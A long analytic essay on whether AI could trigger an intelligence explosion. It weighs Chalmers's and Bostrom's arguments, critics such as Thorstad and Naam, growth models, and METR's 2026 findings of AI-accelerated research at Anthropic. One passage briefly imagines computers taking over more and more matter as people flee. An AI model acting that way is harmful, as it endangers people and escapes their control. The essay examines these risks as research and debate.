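Two weeks is too short to conclude that people can't understand the proof of the full hypothesis. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and experts needed about three years to work through it, even though he wrote it for other people to read. The shorter Lean versions and the partial guides are what one would expect if Deutsch were right. They don't settle the question, though, because machines did much of the simplifying and may produce new proofs faster than people can understand the old ones.

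### When authors don't understand their own papers

The mathematician Terence Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, wants mathematicians to care less about being first to prove something and more about "proof digestion", which includes explaining results and finding the right proof for them. Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that AI's proofs fail this test. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof", since the Riemann hypothesis is true whatever we call the AI's code. But they also observe that the proofs mathematicians write often contain gaps and small mistakes. People can understand the idea of such a proof before anyone has checked every detail, and a proof can also be checked without anyone understanding it.

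Readers can no longer assume that authors understand their own work. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, according to Quanta Magazine, and the real share is probably much higher. The mathematician Johannes Schmitt points out that some people publish long technical manuscripts outside their own field that show the typical signs of AI writing but don't mention AI.

Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers, requires a person to take responsibility for each paper. According to Quanta Magazine, contributors must also disclose how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of the paper they understand. Hexagon relies on them to answer honestly. Asking about understanding would make little sense if contributors always understood the correct papers they submitted. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh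 warns that mathematicians could lose their direct experience of understanding if correct papers can be produced without it.

Checking without understanding works so well in mathematics because people can state precisely what they want proved. Medicine has a rougher equivalent. Surgeons have relied on general anaesthetics since the 1840s, though scientists still disagree about how they work. A clinical trial could show that a drug designed by a machine lowers blood pressure before anyone knows why. But a trial measures only the outcomes its designers thought to include, and only while it runs. If a superintelligence proposed a plan for reorganising an economy over fifty years, people would have no agreed statement for a computer to verify and no second economy to test the plan on. They would have to understand the plan well enough to judge it, or decide whether to trust the machine.

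## The philosophical argument for an intelligence explosion

People will have to judge plans they can't understand only if machines get far ahead of them. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" put machines there, but he left out most of the steps. In 2010 Chalmers filled them in, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false:

1. There will be AI before long.
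2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence: AI is at human level, AI+ is above every human, and AI++ is as far above people as people are above mice. In his argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, periods he chose to be cautious. At the time, he thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years.

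Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. It may be situational, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage, or motivational, such as a decision not to build a successor. If a defeater were defined as anything that prevents superintelligence, the conclusion would be true by definition.

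Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely. Governments might ban the research, or an AI+ might see that creating a successor was against its own interests. When he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government wouldn't attempt one, because a foreign power might then develop the technology first. Sanders and Casar have since proposed a ban. If it worked, it would prevent superintelligence without refuting the argument.

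### Reaching human level, and passing it

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The emulation argument is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be AI. The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

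In 2012, the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on Chalmers's paper. In *Introduction*, the guest editor, Awret (2012), matched many of them to the premises they attacked. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined the worry that evolution needed extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Observers can exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so its evolution on Earth is weak evidence that the task was easy. They thought the separate evolution of intelligence in animals such as octopuses answered part of the worry. Chalmers took the worry seriously enough to rank the evolutionary argument second, behind the argument from emulation.

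Arkady Plotnitsky doubted that anyone could emulate something as complex as a brain. Chalmers replied that it would take roughly a century to simulate individual cells and their connections, another for the rest of the brain, and a third for its body and surroundings. Other critics thought AI would lack understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers answered that engineers could give a machine a robot body and the company of other intelligent machines, and that both of his arguments apply to understanding as much as to intelligence.

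Developers have not needed the three centuries because they used machine learning, which Chalmers had listed as another possible route to AI. It has produced systems that prove famous conjectures and rewrite large programs. Whether these systems already count as AI in his sense depends on how much weight we give to their weaknesses. But it is now hard to believe that those weaknesses will last for centuries, so the first premise looks much more plausible than it did in 2010.

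The second premise relies on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since people can't easily improve it to have more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because a perfect copy of an average brain has average intelligence. Machine learning is a better candidate, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training.

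Selmer Bringsjord assumed that a superintelligence would have to compute things ordinary computers can't, and objected that an ordinary computer could never create such a machine. Chalmers replied that minds from a mouse's to Einstein's can all belong to the same class of computer, which leaves room in that class for minds much more intelligent than Einstein's. Igor Aleksander thought people would need complete knowledge of their own minds to design a better one. Chalmers pointed out that learning methods may take a quite different route from human intelligence. He was right, since developers train language models without fully understanding how the models work.

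Anyone who rejects the second premise must believe that human intelligence is at or near a limit, or that human designers happen to be just good enough to match themselves. Game-playing programs have surpassed the best players, and mathematics programs don't seem to be stopping at the level of the best mathematicians either. We would expect this kind of evidence if the premise were true, but it doesn't prove the premise for intelligence in general.

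### Ten percent, again and again

The third premise is much more demanding. Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and supposes that AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by some ratio, say 10 percent. If AI₁ can design an AI₂ at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and every later machine can do the same, the chain eventually reaches AI++.

This requires what he calls the proportionality thesis: whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent machines rises in proportion. He acknowledges that it may fail. For example, a 10 percent gain might lead to only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The table shows intelligence as a multiple of its starting level when every gain is 10 percent, when each gain is nine-tenths of the one before, and when each is half the one before.

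| Generation | Constant gains | Gains shrink by a tenth | Gains halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.88 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 2.64 | 1.21 |
| Limit | None | 2.65 | 1.21 |

If every generation makes the same percentage gain, intelligence grows without bound. If each gain is half the one before, intelligence levels off about 21 percent above its starting level. Even with the milder slowdown in the middle column, it never reaches three times that level. If the first gain is 10 percent, reaching a hundred times the starting level requires each later gain to be about 98 percent as large as the one before, so the thesis can be nearly true without leading to superintelligence.

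The absence of a ceiling isn't enough either. If successive generations gain 10 percent, then a half of 10 percent, a third of 10 percent, a quarter of 10 percent and so on, intelligence has no upper limit, but it takes more than 600 generations to double.

Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for some type of system, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. If a hundredfold increase in intelligence counts as superintelligence, 49 generations are enough when each is 10 percent more intelligent than the last. Over thirty years, that is one generation about every seven months.

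Drew McDermott objected in the symposium that a series of shrinking increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, because each machine in the series must exceed the last by at least a fixed amount. The logic is correct, but it doesn't help much, because it leaves open why there should always be another machine in the series. Chalmers said that the success of his arguments might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and regretted that none of the commentators had focused on it. However, Awret credits Aleksander with suggesting that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability.

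A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley offered a parody of Good's argument. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone taught to surpass every existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. People have trained teachers for thousands of years without one. Chalmers suggested that a 10 percent better teacher may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and that the brain's capacity sets limits. AI designers can change the machine itself, so they may escape those limits. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone can't establish an explosion.

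### Programming in place of intelligence

Some people deny that intelligence is one measurable thing, so Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires a self-amplifying capacity G, meaning that people can build systems with more of G than they have, and those systems can build others with proportionately more. It also requires that a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H, a capacity we care about. G might be programming ability, and H some kind of reasoning.

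At 10 percent growth per generation, G again takes 49 generations to grow a hundredfold. If H grows a hundredfold only when G grows a thousandfold, H's hundredfold growth takes 73 generations.

This answers the objection that no single scale of intelligence exists, since critics now have to dispute claims about programming ability instead. Chalmers also concludes that H "will explode" along with G, but a loose link between them doesn't guarantee that. Suppose G grows 10% per generation and H rises by one point whenever G grows tenfold. Each point of H then takes about 24 generations, so H rises steadily while G explodes, unless the generations become much shorter.

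There may also be no link between G and the abilities people care about most, which Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle. This is a practical worry because, in recent tests, models that write excellent code have done little better than chance at choosing between proposals for safety research. Chalmers replies that a designer may not need an ability itself if it can build something that has it. For example, he doesn't expect better designers to be happier, but they might be better at creating happy systems. Similarly, a system that was superhuman only at programming might build other systems for the tasks it did badly, but it would need some way to tell whether they worked.

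### A speed-up that nobody notices

Chalmers describes a case in which speed and intelligence grow together. Each machine takes two years of its own time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. As in Yudkowsky's series of doublings, infinitely many generations then fit into four years. But if the gains in intelligence halve each time, the machines after four years are infinitely fast but only 21 percent more intelligent than the first.

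In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asks who would notice an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of software minds in a virtual world. If extra computing power speeds up the whole virtual world uniformly, the inhabitants think faster, but everything around them also happens faster, so they would notice no change unless they looked at the outside world, which would seem to slow down. If the extra power is used to add inhabitants, the society may achieve more, but no individual becomes more intelligent.

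People outside might not recognise an intelligence explosion either. At first they could record events and replay them in slow motion, but eventually their recording would become too slow to keep up. Efficiently compressed information also looks like random noise to anyone who can't decode it. Hutter also points out that intelligence has an upper limit in some worlds. If life consisted entirely of games of noughts and crosses, everyone could learn to play perfectly, and faster computers would only play more drawn games per second.

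Chalmers doubted that a speed-up would be so uniform. He thought that some processes would probably stay at their old speed, and that the inhabitants could notice the difference new algorithms made. Hutter himself describes a very noticeable case, in which the computers take over more and more matter and people have to flee. So an explosion of speed could be dangerous even if nobody recognised it as an explosion of intelligence.

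### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's book on superintelligence treats the same question as a matter of rates:

dI/dt = O/R

I is the system's intelligence. O is "optimization power", the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. R is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement, measured by the effort it takes to raise I by one unit. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* quotes Bostrom's warning that such equations are "intended for illustration only", and adds that he treats intelligence as a single quantity only for simplicity. The equations are still useful for working out what different assumptions imply.

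| Design effort | Resistance | Growth in intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | Linear |
| Rises in proportion to I | Rises in proportion to I | Linear |
| Rises in proportion to I | Constant | Exponential |
| Rises in proportion to I | Falls as 1/I | Hyperbolic |

The second row comes from *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017). The machine gets better at research, but the research gets harder at the same rate, so the two cancel out. That might happen if the machine makes the easy improvements first.

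Benthall then argues that prediction, an essential part of intelligence, is hard for a system to improve by itself. It can make its calculations more accurate until they are perfect, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It can't intelligently revise its starting assumptions without evidence, and new evidence has to come from outside. This is a good argument against an explosion in a machine with fixed hardware and no new data. Hutter likewise finds an explosion implausible with fixed computing power. But AI companies keep buying chips and collecting data, and we can't tell from the existence of a limit how far present systems are from it.

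Bostrom expected resistance to be low. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his book, explains that he calls the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence a fast takeoff if it lasts minutes to days, a moderate one if it lasts months or years, and a slow one if it lasts decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely.

### Turing, Moore's law and the burden of proof

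Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence but thinks neither Chalmers nor Bostrom justifies the growth that is supposed to follow. Thorstad first argues that proponents need extraordinary evidence to claim that growth will accelerate until machines surpass people in intelligence by as much as people surpass mice. Showing that such growth is possible is not enough, especially because research tends to get harder and a single bottleneck can slow the whole process.

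The principle is sound, but people can disagree about how extraordinary the claim is. Hutter cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it began and every 15 years since the industrial revolution. These figures don't measure the intelligence of individual minds, but they show that growth has sped up greatly at least twice, which makes another acceleration less surprising. Bostrom's takeoff within years also needs stronger evidence than Chalmers's within decades.

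Thorstad next challenges the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers expects a 10 percent increase in intelligence to bring breakthroughs that make the next increase larger than 10 percent. As an example, he says that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, but Turing's work led to the computer while the average person's led to nothing important.

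Thorstad observes that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It can't show that returns stay high over dozens of generations. It is also a step from nothing to something, like the advances that Vinding thinks can happen only once.

The example also shifts from intelligence to design ability. Thorstad thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent machines. If so, greater intelligence doesn't reliably bring greater design ability. Chalmers could avoid this by talking only about design ability, as the version with G allows. But then the machines Turing designed would have to be good designers themselves, and it isn't obvious that they could design anything. Turing's advantage in design ability would also have to be small, and the computer is good evidence that it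 was large.

Bostrom gives more reasons than Chalmers, but Thorstad finds them weak. Three are plausible: engineers could quickly improve the first brain emulation, a system could learn from a much larger library, and it could run on more hardware. None of these shows that improvement would continue to superintelligence, since people already have the Library of Congress and it hasn't made them superintelligent. Bostrom's other two reasons are that one clever software insight might be enough and that a system might become general enough to improve itself rapidly. Thorstad thinks these restate the hope they are supposed to support. *Superintelligence 6* also judges the case weak, because a system can exploit a stock of unused hardware or text only once. On that reading, Bostrom has to rely on a huge increase in design effort.

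Bostrom uses Moore's law to argue for hyperbolic growth. Suppose that roughly constant effort has been doubling the capacity of computers, I, every 18 months. Each doubling of capacity then doubles the monthly gain from the same effort, so resistance to improvement must be falling as 1/I. If the system later does the design work itself, with effort proportional to I, its growth rate (effort divided by resistance) is proportional to I².

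Thorstad replies that effort wasn't constant, since sustaining Moore's law took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, and that capacity isn't intelligence. The first correction weakens the argument less than it seems to. With a doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about 3 million times over those 43 years. The number added each month grew by the same factor while research effort grew only eighteenfold, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. If we put these figures into Bostrom's model and again let design effort rise in proportion to I, then I grows at a rate proportional to about I^1.8 and still reaches infinity at a finite date.

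The objection to Bostrom therefore depends on the second correction. If each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, just as it adds a roughly fixed number of Elo points in chess, then resistance rose eighteenfold over the period, and Moore's law is evidence against an explosion. Thorstad's argument is stronger than Bostrom's here, because nobody has shown that a machine with twice as many transistors is twice as good at designing machines.

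### Copies of Ava

The proportionality thesis therefore remains unproved, and so does the third premise, which depends on it. Nobody has shown whether 49 successive gains of 10 percent are possible. But if the first two premises are true, there will be machines more intelligent than any person, and they can be fast and numerous even if they never get much more intelligent. Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He thinks its lead over us would be at least comparable to our lead over a dog.

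The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, treat this fallback as a position of its own. Kirk-Giannini announces their reply to the sceptics in a forum post, *rebooting the singularity*. They distinguish a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model.

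Part of their case depends on how much research extra copies of an AI researcher would do. Kirk-Giannini imagines Ava, a talented researcher whom a laboratory could duplicate. If the laboratory hired people instead, it would soon run out of candidates as good as Ava, while every copy would match her. The copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and develop new ones.

A commenter on the post replied that a few copies might increase output in proportion, but a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory", with nobody to notice their shared blind spots. Returns would diminish as the number of copies grew. That is a good reason to doubt that a thousand Avas would do the work of a thousand different researchers. But if they did the work of even a hundred, AI research could speed up considerably without any machine becoming more intelligent than Ava.

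## Diminishing returns, feedback and the evidence from AI research

A thousand copies of a talented researcher would speed up AI research at first. They would also use up the easy discoveries sooner, and each later one might take more work. Whether this leads to an intelligence explosion depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining discoveries. Economists have a simple model of this, and this year outsiders looked inside one AI company to see which is growing faster.

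### Fishing in a deep pond

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without restocking it. The first fish caught are near the surface and easy to fool. The rest are shrewder and live deeper, so the wait between catches grows from minutes to days or weeks. In the United States, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. The productivity of the research behind Moore's law also fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

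Human research slows partly because each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. Machines would have an advantage here, since they can absorb a large body of knowledge easily. But Thorstad points out that ideas get harder to find as the easier ones are used up, and this would affect machines too. Even a mild decline in productivity becomes severe when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

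A single slow step, such as waiting for experiments, can also hold up a whole project. If that step took a tenth of the time and machines did everything else instantly, the project would go only ten times as fast. Thorstad expects some steps to be hard to speed up, especially in hardware, where someone has to mine materials, build factories and generate power. The transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. A tenfold speed-up would still be dramatic, fitting a decade of progress into a year, but it would not be an intelligence explosion.

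Thorstad's remaining objection is that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess and other fields. Thompson and colleagues, whom Thorstad cites, found the same pattern in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. If machine intelligence follows this pattern, its exponential growth would require computing power to grow much faster than exponentially.

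### Harder ideas against more researchers

All of this could be true and research could still accelerate, if the supply of researchers grew fast enough. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much a given set of chips can do with it, and let L be the amount of research labour. In suitable units,

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × L^c

The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.5, the percentage growth rate a team of fixed size can achieve falls by 29 percent every time the software doubles in quality. The exponent c measures the return to labour and is normally below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If c is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 52 percent faster.

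With a fixed number of human researchers, progress slows as the software improves. Now suppose that AI does the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = A^(1+c−b)

If c is greater than b, the exponent is above 1 and growth is hyperbolic. If c is smaller than b, new ideas become harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows even though machines do all the work. Each doubling takes 2^(b−c) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that c is 0.6 and that the first doubling takes six months.

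| | b = 0.5 | b = 0.6 | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in length per doubling | 7% shorter | None | 15% longer |
| Tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 6 months | 21 months |
| First ten doublings | 3.7 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| First twenty doublings | 5.6 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| Reaches infinity | After 7.5 years | Never | Never |

Twenty doublings make software about a million times as efficient. They take under six years in the left-hand column and half a century in the right-hand one, and the only difference between the two cases is how fast new ideas get harder to find. The cases would be hard to distinguish from the first doubling or two.

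The model accounts for Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find, and it can still produce an explosion. It doesn't address the point about linear performance. If each doubling adds a fixed amount of ability, as it roughly does in chess, a millionfold improvement amounts to about twenty equal steps. The model can't show whether twenty such steps in research ability would be enough to leave every human far behind.

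It also assumes that doubling A doubles the useful labour. If copies share the same blind spots, or people still have to approve each experiment, labour might grow only as A^q, with q below 1. The condition for acceleration is then qc > b. With c at 0.6 and b at 0.5, q has to be above 0.83, so fairly modest limits like these would prevent the explosion.

### Reading the exponents from history

Researchers cannot observe b and c directly, but they can infer the ratio c/b from past growth. If software improves at a steady percentage rate, growth in research labour must be exactly offsetting the growing difficulty, so c/b equals the growth rate of software divided by that of labour. Suppose software doubles every six months. If labour had to double every 7.2 months to sustain that, c/b is 1.2, as in the left-hand column. If labour had to double every 4.5 months, c/b is 0.75, as in the right-hand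 column.

Chips pass this test easily, as they did in Bostrom's model. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so the ratio is about 5. A large fall in research productivity therefore doesn't by itself rule out an intelligence explosion.

The economy as a whole gives a much lower figure. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu take it from a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who put the ratio for the United States at about 0.32. On that figure, a loop that ran through ideas alone would fade. But Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, add a second loop. An economy whose workers are machines can also spend its output on building more workers. They write output as

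Y = A × K^β

where K is capital, including AI workers, and show that growth is hyperbolic if c/b + β is greater than 1. If twice as many machines and AI workers produce twice as much, β is 1 and the sum is 1.32. The sum stays above 1 as long as β is above 0.68. So two loops, neither of which would run away alone, can do so together.

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider whether the economy could grow explosively without new ideas. They use an estimate that the brain does about 10^15 operations a second, so a machine equivalent would cost about $15,000 at the hardware prices of the time. If AI software became as efficient as the brain, and society saved at least a fifth of its income, building more AI workers could alone make the economy grow by more than 30 percent a year. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at "about even", and consider regulation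 one of the more credible obstacles.

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, objects that a small change in the assumptions can overturn the result. If the return to research falls towards zero as the number of AI researchers grows, the sum drops to β, and growth eventually fades if β is even slightly below 1. It also argues that ideas don't carry over freely between industries, since a better way to make pizza may not help anyone make hamburgers, and that people can consume only so much in a 24-hour day. These are good reasons to doubt that a ratio estimated from past research will hold in an economy full of AI researchers. The point about consumption applies less to an explosion in AI research, because a laboratory can keep improving its software without selling more to consumers.

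Economic growth also differs from growth in intelligence. An economy with billions of AI workers no cleverer than people could grow by 30 percent a year.

### Better software on the same chips

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine the narrower case of AI research in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They suppose that AI can do all the remote work of a human researcher at an AI company, and that the number of chips then stays fixed. This sets aside Thorstad's points about factories and power stations, because all further progress has to come from software.

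Eth and Davidson's estimate starts with how fast software improves. The computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which means training efficiency doubled every 16 months. Efficiency doubled every four months in Go and every 25 days in the video game Dota, though those estimates are rougher and cover shorter periods. For language models, the best estimate was that training efficiency doubled every eight months, while the cost of running a model of given quality halved about every four. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of six months for both training and running efficiency. They compared this with the growth in the number of human researchers and concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing. If so, c/b is above 1 by the test above, and the first systems able to fully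 automate AI research could build dramatically better ones within months.

The uncertainty is large enough to reverse the conclusion. The 95 percent interval for the training estimate runs from 5 to 14 months. If research effort doubled every eight months over the same period, an invented figure, the ratio would be 1.6 at the fast end and 0.57 at the slow end.

Counting researchers may also overstate their contribution. AI companies bought far more computing power over those years, and researchers used it to run experiments. If part of the progress came from the extra computing power, then the return to labour is lower than it looks, and a large number of AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Training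 could also cause delays, since each new model can take months. In the left-hand column of the table, the eleventh doubling takes only three months, so training runs would have to get shorter for the pace to keep rising. Eth and Davidson expect more efficient algorithms to shorten them.

Many improvements work much better on large training runs than on small ones. In a made-up example from Davidson (2026), a new design improves efficiency by 10 percent in a small run and fourfold in one that uses 100,000 times as much computing. A company whose computing power had stopped growing would miss such gains. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson concludes that this weakens the case for such an explosion, but probably only slightly. Companies seem to measure progress every few months, too short a time for their computing power to grow much, so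 most of the measured gain should be achievable without more computing power. Davidson is guessing about how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released this year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates have usually been too high. This favours Eth and Davidson, because a software explosion is more plausible if better algorithms already account for most of the progress. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports the worry about experiments. Both claims can be true if researchers need many chips for the experiments that show them how to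 train models with less computing power.

### Twice the pace at Anthropic

There is strong evidence that AI already does much of this research. In September, more than 20 researchers warned through a University of Cambridge programme that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. According to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), they cited Anthropic's own figures, which put AI's share of the company's approved code at a few percent in January 2025 and over 80 percent by May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did with only light supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

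Those figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much it speeds the work up. If AI did 26 percent of the work in no time and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74 percent, or smaller, because checking the AI's work takes time.

From mid-August to late October, staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees to measure how fast its models were improving. They estimated that the models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). The interval is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D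 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought that AI's help probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck or steep decline in returns that would prevent further acceleration.

In the model, if c is 0.6, doubling the pace takes 3.2 times as much research labour. It's plausible that AI has increased research labour that much at a company where it writes most of the code.

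Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models, and it was free to publish its main conclusions. It also disagreed with Anthropic on one point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

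METR's tests of public models also point to fast progress. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

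Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential, however short that time is. The earlier version of METR's graph showed a doubling time of about four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The drop to 3.6 months may be a slight acceleration or an effect of the new tasks.

Models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* is compatible with these results. It finds acceleration on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Progress on another test, WeirdML, did not speed up in the same way, though there were too few early results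 to be sure. If choosing what to study is the slow step in AI research, these models are improving fastest at the steps that delay it least.

### What the sceptics dispute

Some of the disagreement is about facts. In September 2026, Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI progress showed no signs of accelerating, that keeping up the pace took exponentially more resources, and that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On the simplest reading, each step of progress now leads to another 10 to 20 percent of a step, which leads to another 1 to 4 percent, and so on. Together, these gains would add only 11 to 25 percent to the progress that was happening anyway. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology.

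METR's assessment appeared about six weeks later and contradicts the claim that nothing has sped up, at least for well-specified tasks at one company. Naam had no access to Anthropic's internal data, so METR's finding deserves more weight on that point. It is weaker evidence against Naam's estimate of the loop, because a pace that has doubled once may not double again. If AI raises research labour to 3.2 times its old level and then adds nothing more, the pace doubles at first, but with b at 0.5 it is back to its old level by the time the software is four times as good. Labour has to keep growing to sustain the faster pace, and nobody outside the companies can yet see whether each improvement in their models brings enough additional research.

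Naam and the Cambridge group also disagree about how much adding workers would help. Hinton and the others think a single developer could one day run an AI workforce equal to millions of top researchers. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that many agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains. In the model, this disagreement is about the value of c. A million times the labour raises the pace about 4,000-fold if c is 0.6, but only about 16-fold if c is 0.2.

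Other disagreements start from the same facts. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the published version alongside Anthropic's safety policy. The policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, while the company told investors that it "may imminently" do so. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, so the forecast depends almost entirely on whether it does compound.

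The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan drew almost the opposite conclusion from Anthropic's chart of how much of its work AI does. Narayanan argues that handing tasks to AI doesn't necessarily automate a whole process, and that automating a process doesn't necessarily speed up progress, let alone cause an explosion. Many software teams now let AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship products only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. Narayanan expects people to keep the essential but hard-to-specify work that falls between well-defined tasks, and notes that the highest level of automation on the chart is still at zero. Individual scientists can become more productive while science as a whole slows down, and Narayanan thinks AI may make this worse if everyone gets similar ideas from similar models.

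The precedent from software is a good reason not to treat the 80 percent figure as a measure of progress. It is a weaker objection to METR's estimate, which concerns what new models can do, not how much code Anthropic's staff produce. Narayanan's argument about the work between tasks is more serious, and the poor results on judgment support it for now. It would fail if AI also learned to do that work, and Narayanan accepts that AI may soon overcome some of its present weaknesses.

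*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think tank IFP, strikes about the right balance. It finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says that people understand much less about how far this will speed up AI progress. Better data would help, but the public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic have each recently published a curve of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Pachocki proposed this measure as a basis for shared limits on development. Kaplan points out that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. A more direct test, for which no company has published results, would be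 whether software keeps improving faster when AI does more of the research and the amount of computing stays the same.

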